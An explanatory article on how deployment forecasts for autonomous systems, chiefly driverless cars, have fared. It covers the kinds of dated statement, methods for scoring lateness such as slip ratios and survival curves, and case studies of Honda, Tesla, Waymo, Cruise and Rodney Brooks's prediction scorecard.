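# How Regulators' Deployment Forecasts for Autonomous Systems Have Fared

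## What counts as a deployment forecast

An autonomous system is a machine or program that does a job without a person operating it, such as a car with nobody at the wheel, a cargo ship with no crew aboard, or software that reads and reports on a medical scan without a doctor. A deployment forecast is a statement that such a system will be in use by a given date. Companies, ministries and regulators have issued many of them, especially for cars, but also for ships, medical software and airliners flown by a single pilot. Legislators use these dates to schedule new laws, cities use them to plan roads and parking, and employers use them to decide how many drivers or pilots to train.

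Many of these dates have passed without the event. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global safety rules for fully automated driving, and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) placed the adoption "a decade after early predictions of widespread automated driving failed to materialise". About two years earlier, Richard Damm, who chaired the UN working party on automated vehicles, had said that the group planned to have the rules ready for mid-2026, according to Highways News' *Autonomous car rules advancing faster than the vehicles themselves, says the UN*. The group met that date, but it was for a document, whereas the missed dates were for cars on the road. Judging a date therefore requires knowing what sort of statement it is and which event would make it true.

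### Four kinds of dated statement

A best estimate is the date its author believes in. If that date is a median, the event is as likely to come before it as after it, and about half the events in a large set of such estimates should happen by their forecast dates. Academics, analysts and forecasting groups publish best estimates. Company engineers also make them, but often don't share them outside the company. A forecaster who misses loses little beyond some reputation for accuracy.

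A target is a date that a government or company says it wants to meet. McConnell's *Demystifying the Black Art of Software Estimation* gives the example of a software release that must be ready to show at a trade fair in May. The fair's schedule sets that date, however long the work takes. McConnell distinguishes targets from commitments, which are promises to deliver a defined product, at a defined quality, by a certain date, and observes that executives who ask for an "estimate" often want a commitment or a plan for hitting a target. The wording of a public announcement such as "Driverless by 2021" seldom shows whether it is a belief, a wish or a promise.

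Targets and forecasts also come with different incentives. A minister or chief executive who announces an early target date immediately gains press coverage, investment and recruits, and may also push their own staff to work faster. If the target is missed, the embarrassment comes years later and may fall on a successor. Someone can therefore sensibly set a target while privately giving it a one-in-five chance, so a missed target is weak evidence that they misjudged the technology. But when a target names a date of use, the public plans around it as it would around any forecast, so it is fair to check it as a deployment forecast as long as it is still labelled a target.

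A rulemaking timetable gives the dates by which a regulator plans to write, adopt or apply rules. The United States regularly publishes one, the Unified Agenda, in which 78 federal agencies list the rules they are working on, mostly those they expect to act on within twelve months. The Regulatory Information Service Center, in its *Introduction to the Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2026), writes that agencies have tried to predict accurately but that "dates and schedules are subject to change", and that they have no legal obligation to keep to the Agenda's schedules. An agency therefore faces almost no consequences for missing an Agenda date. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises on how agencies work, considers the Agenda a reasonable predictor of some agency actions but warns that its estimated dates may be wrong.

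Entries can also stay on the agenda for years. According to the National Law Review, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has kept one rulemaking on driverless vehicle designs open since 2018. *The Department of Transportation's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes another entry, on how to measure the safety of automated driving. In July 2026 that entry was still at the "pre-rule" stage, when an agency is deciding whether to start a rulemaking.

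A statutory deadline is a date, set in law by a legislature, by which an agency must act. In 1990, for instance, the US Congress gave the Environmental Protection Agency twelve months to issue guidance on vehicle inspections. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* (2018) describes what can happen when an agency misses a deadline. People harmed by the delay can ask a court to order the agency to act, though the court cannot dictate what the rule will contain. Congressional committees can call hearings or threaten the agency's budget. Some statutes add a "hammer", a penalty that takes effect automatically. Under a 1984 law on hazardous waste, certain disposal methods became illegal if the agency had not regulated them in time.

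Agencies still miss about half of these deadlines. Atherley (2015), in *Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines*, collected more than 4,320 of them from 1995 to 2014. Agencies met between 46 and 51 per cent of the nearly 2,700 with usable records, even by a generous count that accepted interim rules as finished ones. They met nearly 80 per cent of the deadlines that judges had set. Agencies miss legislators' deadlines partly because legislators choose dates without knowing how long the work takes, or without paying for it. Congress gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission three years to process the licence for a waste site at Yucca Mountain, for example, then repeatedly failed to fund the work (Mastrodimos, 2023, *Self-Imposed Agency Deadlines*).

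Mastrodimos mainly studies agencies that write binding deadlines into their own regulations. Mastrodimos found only a handful of cases, and suggests that officials do this to commit their successors to a policy and to convince companies that enforcement will come. Agencies also set their own dates in the Unified Agenda, but missing a deadline in a regulation can expose them to lawsuits.

Rulemaking timetables and statutory deadlines are often treated as deployment forecasts. They give the date of a rule, not the date a machine will be in use. The UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* gives the second half of 2027 as the date for the detailed regulations on automated vehicles. A reader who takes this to mean "driverless cars in 2027" is also assuming that some company will be ready by then, will apply, and will pass.

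### Four milestones

Even a sincere estimate cannot be checked until someone defines "in use", which can refer to any of four events. Capability means the system works under stated conditions. Authorisation means the law allows it. Availability means the public can use it. Scale means it has reached a stated share of use, such as a tenth of all taxi trips.

Take an invented city where, in 2012, a newspaper announces "driverless taxis by 2018".

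| Milestone | What happens | Year | Was "by 2018" right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | A car completes the company's test routes with nobody aboard | 2016 | Yes, with two years to spare |
| Authorisation | The regulator gives the company a permit to carry passengers | 2018 | Yes |
| Availability | Anyone in the city can order a ride | 2020 | No, two years late |
| Scale | One taxi trip in ten is driverless | 2026 | No, eight years late |

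The company can point to 2016 and its critics to 2026, and both dates are accurate. Any measure of lateness, whether the slip (the time between the forecast date and the event) or the slip ratio (the time the event took divided by the time forecast), depends on which row the headline referred to. Headlines usually did not specify the row, and the people who wrote them have a strong incentive to choose it afterwards.

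The milestones can come in a different order. Rules can be ready before the machines are. Francois Guichard, secretary of the UN working party, told Highways News that settling the rules first was in line with earlier advances in motoring.

Authorisation also happens in several steps on different dates, and "legal by 2027" could refer to nearly any of them. The UN forum adopted its regulation on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A week earlier, the UK Department for Transport, in *Automated vehicles* (2026), had expected it to come into force in early 2027. Britain's own Automated Vehicles Act dates from 2024, and its detailed regulations are due in 2027. A company must then still get a particular vehicle authorised.

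### Where the person stops driving

Forecasts for cars often name a level of automation. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering standards body SAE International, defines six. At Level 0 a person does all the driving. At Level 1 the system either steers or controls speed, and at Level 2 it does both, but the person must still watch the road and step in at once when needed. At Level 3 the system does all the driving under set conditions, such as slow motorway traffic, and the person need not watch the road but must take over when asked. At Level 4 the system also handles its own failures, stopping safely if necessary, so anyone aboard is a passenger. At Level 5 it does the same without the set conditions, on any road a competent human could manage. A driverless car, meaning one that operates with nobody aboard who is responsible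 for driving it, is in practice at Level 4 or 5.

A forecast that gives a level of automation without the operating conditions is a poor one. SAE International notes that Level 4 vehicles have run for decades as airport shuttles and people movers on enclosed courses, so "Level 4 by 2020" was already literally true when it was predicted. Level 4 is far harder to achieve on open city streets, in rain and mixed traffic, and only a forecast that names the roads, speeds and weather distinguishes the two cases.

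### Permission before use

Some products need a regulator's approval before they can be sold, while others can be sold first, with the maker answering for faults later. Cars fall under either system, depending on the country.

According to the Department for Transport, a self-driving vehicle in Britain needs type approval, which checks that it meets technical standards, and then authorisation, which checks that it can drive itself safely and legally. It is then monitored for as long as it is in service. In the United States, according to NHTSA, companies test their own vehicles and certify that they meet the federal standards, and NHTSA investigates and recalls vehicles afterwards.

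Those American standards assume a human driver. A driverless car that keeps its steering wheel and pedals can comply with them and needs no federal permit, though state rules vary. A car built without controls generally needs an exemption, which covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. By July 2025 NHTSA had issued one such exemption, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025). Removing the steering wheel can therefore change the authorisation date by years, even if the driving software stays the same.

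Regulators who give permission usually ask whether the new system is at least as safe as what it replaces. How hard that test is to meet depends on its wording. In Britain, section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act, headed *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires principles that aim at safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers". The UN regulation sets nearly the same standard. In the United States, one of the four legal grounds for an exemption compares vehicles instead of drivers. It requires an overall safety level "at least equal" to that of nonexempt vehicles, as quoted in NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026).

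A careful and competent driver is a higher standard than an average one, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. When an earlier British government proposed the higher standard, 56 per cent of respondents were in favour and 39 per cent against. Some opponents wanted a stricter standard, while others doubted that the machines could meet this one. A system might well match the average driver some years before it matches the careful one, so a forecast of authorisation is partly a forecast of which standard the regulator will choose.

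Proving equivalence also takes time because fatal crashes are rare. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, which is roughly the American rate. If a driverless fleet were exactly as dangerous, the chance of its covering *N* miles without a fatal crash would be e^(−*N*/100 million), which drops below 5 per cent only when *N* reaches about 300 million. A thousand cars driving 50,000 miles a year each would need six years to cover that distance, without a fatal crash or a software change big enough to restart the count. Less severe crashes are more common, so their rates can be compared sooner. The Department for Transport cites research by Waymo, an American driverless-taxi company, that found 85 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles with no human driver. That is useful evidence about injuries, but by the calculation above the mileage is far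 too low to settle the question of deaths.

Under the department's draft principles, vehicles are judged on how they control their movement, anticipate hazards, obey traffic rules, deal with other road users, and adapt to conditions. Examiners can test all of these behaviours before a fleet exists. The department openly states that this approach assumes vehicles that behave like careful drivers will turn out to be as safe as careful drivers.

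### Who regulates what

In the United States, NHTSA sets and enforces safety standards for cars, while the states make their own rules for automated vehicles. In the United Kingdom, the Secretary of State for Transport decides whether a self-driving vehicle may use the roads, and the Vehicle Certification Agency handles type approval. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency certifies aircraft and drafts the rules on how airlines fly them, including how many pilots must be in the cockpit. The International Maritime Organization, a UN agency, writes the safety rules for international shipping, and the countries that register the ships enforce them. The Food and Drug Administration decides which medical devices, including diagnostic software, companies may sell in the United States.

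## How to score a dated forecast

To score a deployment forecast, the scorer traces it to its original source and date, classifies it, writes down the event that would make it true, looks up what happened, and calculates how late the event was. The order matters because a scorer who starts from the outcome will tend to pick whichever reading of the forecast fits that outcome.

### From headline to criterion

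Forecasts change as people repeat them. According to Honda (2017), the Japanese carmaker's summary of a June 2017 speech, its then chief executive, Takahiro Hachigo, said the company would "strive to achieve the technological establishment" of Level 4 automated driving in personal cars by around 2025. The trade news site Just Auto reported the same day that Honda was targeting 2025 for the introduction of such vehicles. Honda could meet Hachigo's aim by developing the technology without selling it, so anyone scoring the news report would hold the company to a harder promise than he made.

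Repetition also makes one forecast look like many. In *Building on the Past to Help Prepare the Workforce for the Future*, Agrawal, Schuster and colleagues found 100 articles with dates for automated cars, but most of the dates came from other sources. After they traced the citations and removed duplicates, 43 sources of original forecasts remained. Thirty articles quoting one company's date count as one forecast. If the company renews or revises that date a year later, it has made a new statement, and the scorer should keep both as a series in date order.

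The next step is to record what kind of statement the forecast is (best estimate, target, rulemaking timetable or statutory deadline) and which milestone it concerns. The verbs help identify the kind, as when "strive to achieve" marks a fairly soft target. If the wording fits two milestones, scoring both and publishing both results is better than choosing between them.

The forecast next needs a resolution criterion, the observable event that settles whether it came true. "Driverless taxis in big cities by 2020" is too vague to score, because a generous reader could count an engineer's test ride and a strict one could reject a service that covers only half of each city. A usable criterion might be: "By 31 December 2020, any adult can order and pay for a taxi with nobody in the driver's seat in at least two of the ten largest US cities, according to the operators' published service maps."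 This specifies the place, the users, the number of cities, the deadline and the evidence.

"By 2020" can mean before the year starts or before it ends, and the two deadlines are a year apart. Scorers can use the last day of the named year unless the forecast rules that out, as long as they apply the same convention to every forecast in the set.

Ideally the scorer writes the criterion before looking at the outcome. This is difficult with old forecasts, since most people who care about driverless cars already know roughly what happened. One remedy is to have one person write the criteria from the original statements, with the companies' names removed, and another look up the outcomes. Two people can also score the whole set separately and publish the cases on which they disagree.

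### Honda's Level 3 car

The other date in Hachigo's speech has led to such a disagreement. Honda said that it would "realize automated driving technologies for use on highways in 2020". One of these would let the driver stop watching the road in congested traffic, which corresponds to Level 3. On 4 March 2021, Honda announced that it would begin leasing a Legend saloon with such a system the next day (Honda, 2021). It offered 100 cars, only in Japan and only for lease, at a list price of 11 million yen.

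Gizmodo Australia (2021) counted Honda's 2017 forecast as met three months late and congratulated the company on a reasonable estimate. Agrawal and colleagues used a different milestone, recording it as a forecast of mass production of Level 3 cars, and listed it as unrealised in September 2022.

| Milestone | What happened | Date | Score against "in 2020" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Japan's transport ministry approved the Level 3 system | Announced 11 November 2020 | Met |
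| Availability | Leasing began in Japan | 5 March 2021 | 64 days late |
| Scale | Mass production | Not by September 2022 | Missed |

The disagreement is over the word "mass", which does not appear in Honda's summary of the speech. Fortune (2017) described a plan to market a car that could drive itself on highways. Just Auto described a plan for "Honda and Acura vehicles" with Level 3 on motorways. Both descriptions concern availability, so the fairer score is about two months late.

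Still, the success was narrow. The plan Just Auto described covered two brands, while the 2021 announcement covered one model in one country. A road planner who took the forecast to mean that Level 3 Hondas would be common in 2021 would have been badly wrong, even though Honda came close to its date.

### Slip, slip ratio and slide rate

Slip is the simplest measure of lateness:

slip = date of the event − forecast date

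The slip for the Honda lease is 5 March 2021 minus 31 December 2020, or 64 days. A negative slip means the event came early.

Slip alone can mislead, because two years late is a bad result for a one-year forecast and a good one for a twenty-year forecast. The slip ratio takes the length of the forecast into account:

slip ratio = (date of the event − day of the forecast) ÷ (forecast date − day of the forecast)

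Hachigo spoke on 8 June 2017, 1,302 days before the end of 2020 and 1,366 days before leasing began. The ratio is 1,366 ÷ 1,302, or 1.05, so the car took 5 per cent longer than forecast. A ratio of 1 means the event happened exactly on time, and a ratio of 2 means it took twice as long as forecast.

The result depends on the choices in the earlier steps. If "by 2020" were read as before the year began, the slip would be 14 months and the ratio 1.46. Fortune and Just Auto both reported that Honda had announced its 2020 plan before the speech. Counting from that announcement would add the same number of days to the top and bottom of the fraction, bringing the ratio slightly closer to 1.

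The ratio is also unstable for very short forecasts. If a company promises on 30 November to launch by 31 December and launches a year late, the slip is 12 months but the slip ratio is nearly 13, high enough to distort any average that includes it. For forecasts of less than a year, slip is the safer measure.

The slide rate applies to a series of revised dates. It measures how many years the forecast date moves for each year that passes:

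slide rate = (newest forecast date − first forecast date) ÷ (day of newest forecast − day of first forecast)

Suppose a company says in 2016 that its driverless lorry will arrive in 2020. In 2018 it changes the date to 2023, and in 2021 to 2025. The date has moved five years in five years, a slide rate of 1, so the lorry is still four years away in 2021, as it was in 2016. Between 2016 and 2018 the rate was 3 ÷ 2, or 1.5, so the date was moving away faster than time was passing. Between 2018 and 2021 it was 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67, so the date was getting closer. A rate of 0 means the company has not changed its date.

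The slide rate is useful because it can be calculated before the event happens. In 2024 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said he expected fully autonomous driving without supervision in Texas and California the following year. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2025) pointed out that this was the eleventh year in a row that Musk had predicted the same milestone for the next year. Musk's forecast therefore had a slide rate of 1 for a decade.

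### Which forecasts to count

Even correct scores will give the wrong average if the forecasts are a biased sample. Gizmodo Australia's article is mostly a list of forecasts that missed badly. Lyft's president said in 2016 that self-driving cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years, and a Baidu executive promised in 2015 that driverless cars would be on sale in China by 2020. Honda is the exception. The writer chose the examples because they had failed, so the list illustrates hype but can't show how often forecasts fail.

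It is better to fix the list of forecasts before the outcomes are known, so that hindsight cannot affect which ones are included. Brooks (2020) uses a web page's list of industry predictions about driverless cars as it stood on 27 March 2017, and adds a mark whenever a date passes. By January 2026, 18 of the 20 dates had passed, and none of the predictions had come true, according to *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026). Brooks's list probably still contains too many bold claims, since a modest forecast from a little-known supplier is less likely to get onto such a page.

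### Forecasts that are still open

Leaving out open forecasts, whose events have not happened yet, also distorts the average. These forecasts can still be scored by their minimum slip and minimum slip ratio, which both rise each day. If someone said in 2018 that an event would happen in 2022, and it had still not happened in 2026, the slip is at least four years and the ratio is at least 8 ÷ 4, or 2.

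Leaving out forecasts whose events have not yet happened makes forecasters look better than they are. For example, a 2021 forecast for 2024 allows three years. If it is scored in 2026, five years have passed, so the event counts as completed only if its slip ratio (actual time divided by forecast time) is 1.67 or less. An event that takes twice as long as forecast will not happen until 2027, so it is missing from the average.

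Medical researchers have the same difficulty when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They usually draw a survival curve, using a method that the statisticians Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958. For forecasts, the curve shows the share still unfulfilled at each slip ratio. Here are six invented forecasts, scored in 2026.

| Forecast | Year of forecast | Forecast date | Year of event | Slip ratio |
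|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2016 | 2020 | 2020 | 1.0 |
| B | 2015 | 2019 | 2021 | 1.5 |
| C | 2021 | 2024 | Open | At least 1.67 |
| D | 2014 | 2018 | 2022 | 2.0 |
| E | 2016 | 2020 | Open | At least 2.5 |
| F | 2017 | 2020 | Open | At least 3.0 |

The calculation covers each slip ratio where an event happened, from lowest to highest. For each one, it takes the forecasts that were still unfulfilled and under observation just before that point and finds the share that stayed unfulfilled. The running product of these shares gives the curve.

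| Slip ratio | Forecasts under observation | Events | Share still unfulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 = 83% |
| 1.5 | 5 | 1 | 5/6 × 4/5 = 67% |
| 2.0 | 3 | 1 | 5/6 × 4/5 × 2/3 = 44% |

Forecast C counts in the first two rows but not in the third. Its ratio had reached only 1.67 by 2026, so nobody can yet know whether it will come true by a ratio of 2.0.

By this method, 56 per cent of the events had happened by the time twice the forecast period had passed, and the median slip ratio is 2.0. If the scorer had dropped the three open forecasts, the median would have been 1.5 and every event would have happened by 2.0. Counting all the open forecasts as failures gives 50 per cent by 2.0, which is slightly too low because C has not yet reached 2.0. The curve ends at 3.0, the longest period observed, and does not show whether the remaining 44 per cent of events will ever happen.

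The method is valid only if the forecasts that drop out early are otherwise like the ones that stay. That may not be true of technology forecasts. Recent forecasts drop out at low ratios because little time has passed since they were made, so older forecasts determine the rest of the curve. If forecasters have become more cautious, the curve will make the newer forecasts look worse than they are.

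If a project is abandoned, its unfulfilled forecasts should still be counted as unfulfilled up to the day of scoring. General Motors, for example, shut down Cruise, its driverless-taxi company, in December 2024. If a scorer stops observing Cruise's unfulfilled forecasts at the shutdown, the calculation gives them the same chance of coming true later as everyone else's, when they had none.

A curve based on six forecasts is also very rough, and a larger set may be less informative than it looks. Twenty companies that forecast driverless taxis will probably be late for many of the same reasons, so their dates are not twenty independent tests. Even so, the curve gives a starting point for correcting a new date.

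### Brooks's scorecard

Brooks, a former director of the artificial intelligence laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has graded his own forecasts in public for eight years. In *My Dated Predictions*, published on 1 January 2018, he argued that people underestimate how long new technologies take to be adopted after the first demonstrations. He gave dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every 1 January until 2050.

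In Brooks's forecasts, "NET 2028" means no earlier than 2028, "BY 2031" means by that year, and "NIML" means not in his lifetime, which he defines as not before 2050. He colours a prediction green if it was accurate, red if he was too pessimistic and blue if he was too optimistic. Each review repeats the original predictions with dated comments beside them, so readers can check each grade against the wording and his reasons.

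Most of the car predictions are weaker tests than they look, because they only rule out an event before a given year. Only one of the 18 in the car table has a "by" date. A "no earlier than" prediction is marked green, for correct, once its year arrives without the event, even if the event is still decades away. For example, Brooks predicted that electric cars would reach 30 per cent of US car sales no earlier than 2027. Their share in 2025 was under 8.5 per cent, so the prediction is correct, yet he calls it probably "wildly optimistic". Brooks has sometimes used a paler blue for such predictions when they went green years ago and the event has still not happened. These predictions are lower limits, so it would be a mistake to calculate slip from them as if they were best estimates.

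The latest edition, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), came out in mid-2026. It drops the long tables and grades seven predictions before their dates, which run from 2026 to 2028. Another 19 remain open, including five marked "not in my lifetime". One of the seven is that driverless taxis would serve 50 of the 100 biggest US cities no earlier than 2028. Waymo had five cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so it would have to grow fivefold in 2027 to reach 50 before 2028. Brooks is very likely right, but a grade given 18 months early is itself a forecast, and a stricter scorer would have waited until the date passed.

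Brooks was too cautious in one important prediction. In 2018 he wrote that a driverless taxi service in a major US city, with passengers free to choose where to get in and out, would come no earlier than 2032. In January 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo's service in San Francisco "looks and feels like this", eight years ahead of his date. He created a new category for the prediction, "hemming and hawing", instead of colouring it red. The category covers things that appear to have happened but differ from what companies had promised, and he used it because people at a remote centre sometimes help Waymo's cars.

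Brooks has some grounds for this, because he wrote in a comment dated January 2019, well before the San Francisco service, that a driverless taxi must have no human driver in the vehicle "or even operating it remotely". But by his own account, Waymo's remote staff only give the car advice, such as to go round a stopped lorry, and do not steer or brake. If driverless means that nobody aboard is responsible for driving, he was too pessimistic by about eight years, and adding a new category after the event hides that error.

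The mid-2026 edition handles the same problem better. For the 50-city prediction, Brooks openly relaxes the criterion to accept services with remote helpers, which makes his prediction easier to prove wrong. Changing a criterion after the forecast is least harmful when the scorer announces the change and it works against the scorer's own forecast.

The original wording of a forecast needs to be preserved, because it can change when the forecast is reprinted. Brooks's 2020 edition gives "NET 2022" for the first driverless taxi service with fixed stops. His 2025 and 2026 editions give "NET 2021", although he states in both that the text of the predictions has not changed since 2018. The difference is probably a copying error, and it does not affect the grade, because Brooks judged in January 2024 that no such service yet existed. A dated copy held by someone else, such as a web archive, would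 show which year he first wrote.

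## Driverless cars: the dates given by companies and researchers

The review by Agrawal and colleagues is the largest collection of dated forecasts for driverless cars, and lists those by researchers and public bodies alongside those by companies. It stops in September 2022. By December 2026, eight more of the dates forecast by companies had passed, and Waymo and Tesla together had more than 5,000 cars in their taxi fleets.

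### The forecasts in the review

Agrawal and colleagues found 2,421 articles and reports in four databases and read 633 in full. Their final set of 43 original sources contains 67 forecasts. Six of these date from 1967 to 1997 and concern automated highways, where equipment built into the road would have guided the cars. The forecasters expected that technology to work within about ten years and to reach the public in 24 to 35 years. Of the other 61 forecasts, eight concern capability, 27 concern availability and 26 concern scale.

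The team looked through news articles and press releases from 2010 to September 2022 for dates given by the major firms working in the United States, and listed 36 forecasts. The search was not systematic because there were too many company announcements.

| Who made the forecasts | Number | Median years ahead | Mean years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published studies (capability and availability) | 35 | 6 | 7.6 |
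| Companies, all forecasts | 36 | 4 | 5.0 |
| Companies, private cars | 20 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| Companies, taxis and deliveries | 10 | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| Companies, technology only | 6 | 1.5 | 5.0 |

Agrawal and colleagues suggest two reasons why companies gave earlier dates than researchers and officials. Companies have a financial interest in early dates, which may bias their forecasts, intentionally or not. Researchers and officials lack current data on the technology and rely on how earlier inventions spread. The first reason is more convincing. The usual comparisons are with smartphones and digital cameras, which spread fast, so relying on them should have made the researchers' dates earlier.

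Researchers may also look more cautious than companies partly because they more often forecast something harder to achieve. Eight of the published availability forecasts were for Level 5, a car that can drive anywhere, and their median was 13 years. The seven for Level 4 had a median of 5 years, and the nine for "Level 4 or 5" had a median of 4, similar to the companies' forecasts.

The review's main finding, that no deployment forecast from companies or researchers had come true by September 2022, is right for mass deployment, which is how its abstract words it, but too strong for availability. In 2015 Ford's then chief executive, Mark Fields, correctly forecast that self-driving cars would be available in defined areas by 2020, though not necessarily from Ford. Agrawal and colleagues count this forecast as unrealised, but they use "self-driving" for cars that still carry a safety driver,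 and they record that the start-up Drive.ai was giving free rides in such cars on set routes in two Texas cities in 2018. In October 2020 Waymo became the first company to offer the public a service with no driver at all, according to Rinehart (2024), in *Your Autonomous Vehicle Ride Might Take a While*.

The review covers only forecasts for the United States or the whole world, so it cannot show whether forecasters elsewhere did better. Agrawal and colleagues also warn that the company list is not exhaustive and may be biased. The most likely bias is towards bold dates, as with Brooks's list.

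### Company dates that have since fallen due

Of the 36 company forecasts, Agrawal and colleagues marked 23 as unrealised, including two for 2022, although that year still had three months left. They left one for 2020 unmarked, although its date had passed. Four have dates of 2030 or later. The remaining eight fell due between late 2022 and the end of 2025, and seven of them can be scored. The exception is Pony.ai's plan to start producing an automotive-grade fleet in 2023, which concerns manufacturing rather than use on the road.

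| Company and year of forecast | Criterion | Due | Position at the deadline | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, 2012 | Driverless cars on sale to private buyers | 2022 | None on sale | Missed |
| Motional, 2020 | Automated taxis with Lyft in several major US cities | 2023 | Las Vegas only, with safety drivers | Missed |
| Aurora, 2019 | Self-driving taxis on the road, from any company | 2024 | Waymo was selling 50,000 rides a week by May 2024 | Met |
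| Continental, 2016 | Cars at Level 3 or above available for motorways | 2025 | Honda had leased 100 in Japan from 2021 | Met, narrowly |
| Nissan, 2016 | A driverless Nissan on sale | 2025 | None on sale | Missed |
| Honda, 2017 | A Level 4 personal car ready for production | 2025 | None on sale | Not shown |
| Renault-Nissan, 2017 | Driverless taxis available | 2025 | Waymo in five US cities, none from the alliance | Met by Waymo, missed by the alliance |

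The scores for Intel, Nissan and the Renault-Nissan alliance are based on the absence of any launch, since companies rarely announce that they have missed a date. Honda is the hardest to score because it could have met its aim without a sale.

The forecasts that came true were about whether any company would do something. Companies' forecasts about their own products were usually wrong, even when a competitor had something similar on the road. An investor in Nissan would care about forecasts of that second kind. Forecasts about whether any company will deploy driverless cars matter more to a city planning its kerbs, and their record is better than the review suggests.

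Chris Urmson lowered the scale of his forecast after a miss. In 2014, when he led Google's car project, he expected self-driving cars to be ubiquitous by 2019, when his son would reach driving age. By 2019 he was running Aurora and spoke of hundreds or perhaps thousands of cars by 2024. "Hundreds" was about right. In spring 2026 each Waymo car was giving between 125 and 170 rides a week, and at that rate Waymo's 50,000 weekly rides in May 2024 imply a fleet of 300 to 400 cars.

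### Two crashes and the retreat from early dates

In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first known death involving a fully autonomous vehicle. Rinehart reports that federal investigators found that the safety driver had been watching television on a phone and that Uber's software was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a marked crossing.

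Uber stopped its programme immediately after the death, according to Brown in *How Elon Musk, Waymo, and Uber All Over-Promised on Autonomous Driving*. Volvo had planned to build and distribute automated cars with Uber by 2021, but Uber sold its self-driving unit to Aurora in December 2020. Rinehart attributes the sale to cost-cutting during the pandemic, which also led Lyft to give up its own unit in 2021. The death therefore better explains a delay in Uber's timetable than the end of its programme.

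Other companies were lowering their expectations by 2019. Autocar's *When will self-driving cars be a reality?* quotes Ford's chief executive, Jim Hackett, as saying that year, "We overestimated the arrival of autonomous vehicles." Ford had promised a self-driving car for 2021. Argo AI, the company developing its software, now said that the car would work only in one part of a city, would have a limited top speed and would not be for sale. Ford had kept the date but reduced what it was promising, a change that a slide rate would not measure. Ford withdrew from Argo in 2022.

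General Motors' Cruise forecast a "commercial launch at scale" by 2019 but did not launch until 2022, in California and Arizona. In 2023 one of its cars hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her 20 feet, and California suspended its licence. Cruise shut down a year later. Authorisation and availability are usually scored as events that happen once, but Cruise had both and lost them. In 2021 General Motors' chief executive, Mary Barra, had said she expected to sell self-driving cars to private buyers by 2030, using Cruise's technology. That forecast is still open, but the shutdown made it less likely to come true.

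Waymo has also had setbacks but has kept operating. It recalled its software after two of its cars hit the same towed pickup truck within minutes. In 2026 it stopped driving on freeways for more than two months, according to Hubbard's *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). Its weekly rides in California were about 9 per cent lower in July and August than in June, then rose to a record in September.

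### Tesla's dates

Six of the 36 company forecasts in the review came from Tesla. Rinehart gives two more Tesla forecasts, and Brooks criticised a 2024 forecast by the company, bringing the total to nine.

| Year of forecast | Forecast | Due |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Tesla making self-driving cars | 2016 |
| 2016 | A coast-to-coast drive with no driver | 2017 |
| 2016 | Driverless cars commercially available | 2018 |
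| 2017 | "True" autonomy, at Level 5 | 2019 |
| 2019 | Self-driving software "feature-complete" | 2019 |
| 2019 | A driverless taxi service using Tesla owners' cars | 2020 |
| 2019 | A car with no steering wheel or pedals | 2021 |
| 2021 | Level 5 technology ready | 2021 |
| 2024 | Unsupervised driving in Texas and California | 2025 |

These forecasts are of different events, ranging from a single filmed drive across the country to a working taxi business. Musk gave each date at most three years in advance, and each passed without the predicted event. He sometimes acknowledged the difficulty. In 2018, Brown reports, he said it was "extremely difficult to achieve a general solution for self-driving that works well everywhere", but he gave three new dates the next year.

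Demonstrations were also a poor guide to progress. Rinehart writes that in 2016 Tesla released a video of a car that seemed to drive itself, and that a former Tesla engineer later testified that he had helped stage it with Musk's knowledge.

Tesla began giving taxi rides in June 2025, with 10 to 12 cars and a supervisor in each. The company's first safety report counts miles driven without a monitor from 22 January 2026, according to *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. If the driverless service began then, it came about five years after Musk's 2020 date for taxis. Tesla runs the fleet itself, and the version using owners' cars has not yet launched. The Cybercab, a two-seater without steering wheel or pedals, joined the service in September 2026, nearly five years after the date Musk gave in 2019.

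The last forecast in the series was the most accurate, with taxis in Texas arriving only three weeks after the date it gave. Anyone who distrusted each new date because earlier ones had been missed would have been right for a decade, but the cars' arrival by 2026 disproved the view that they would never come.

The service then grew quickly. Tesla's total of unsupervised miles rose from 380,000 in late July to over a million by 3 September (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). *特斯拉无人驾驶网约车服务已在美国8个城市运营* (新浪汽车, 2026) reports that in early November Tesla counted eight cities in Texas, Florida and California, but the count does not separate cities with a supervisor in the car from cities without one. *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* (Kothari) puts the fleet at more than 1,300 vehicles in early December and notes that the ten million miles may include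 supervised ones.

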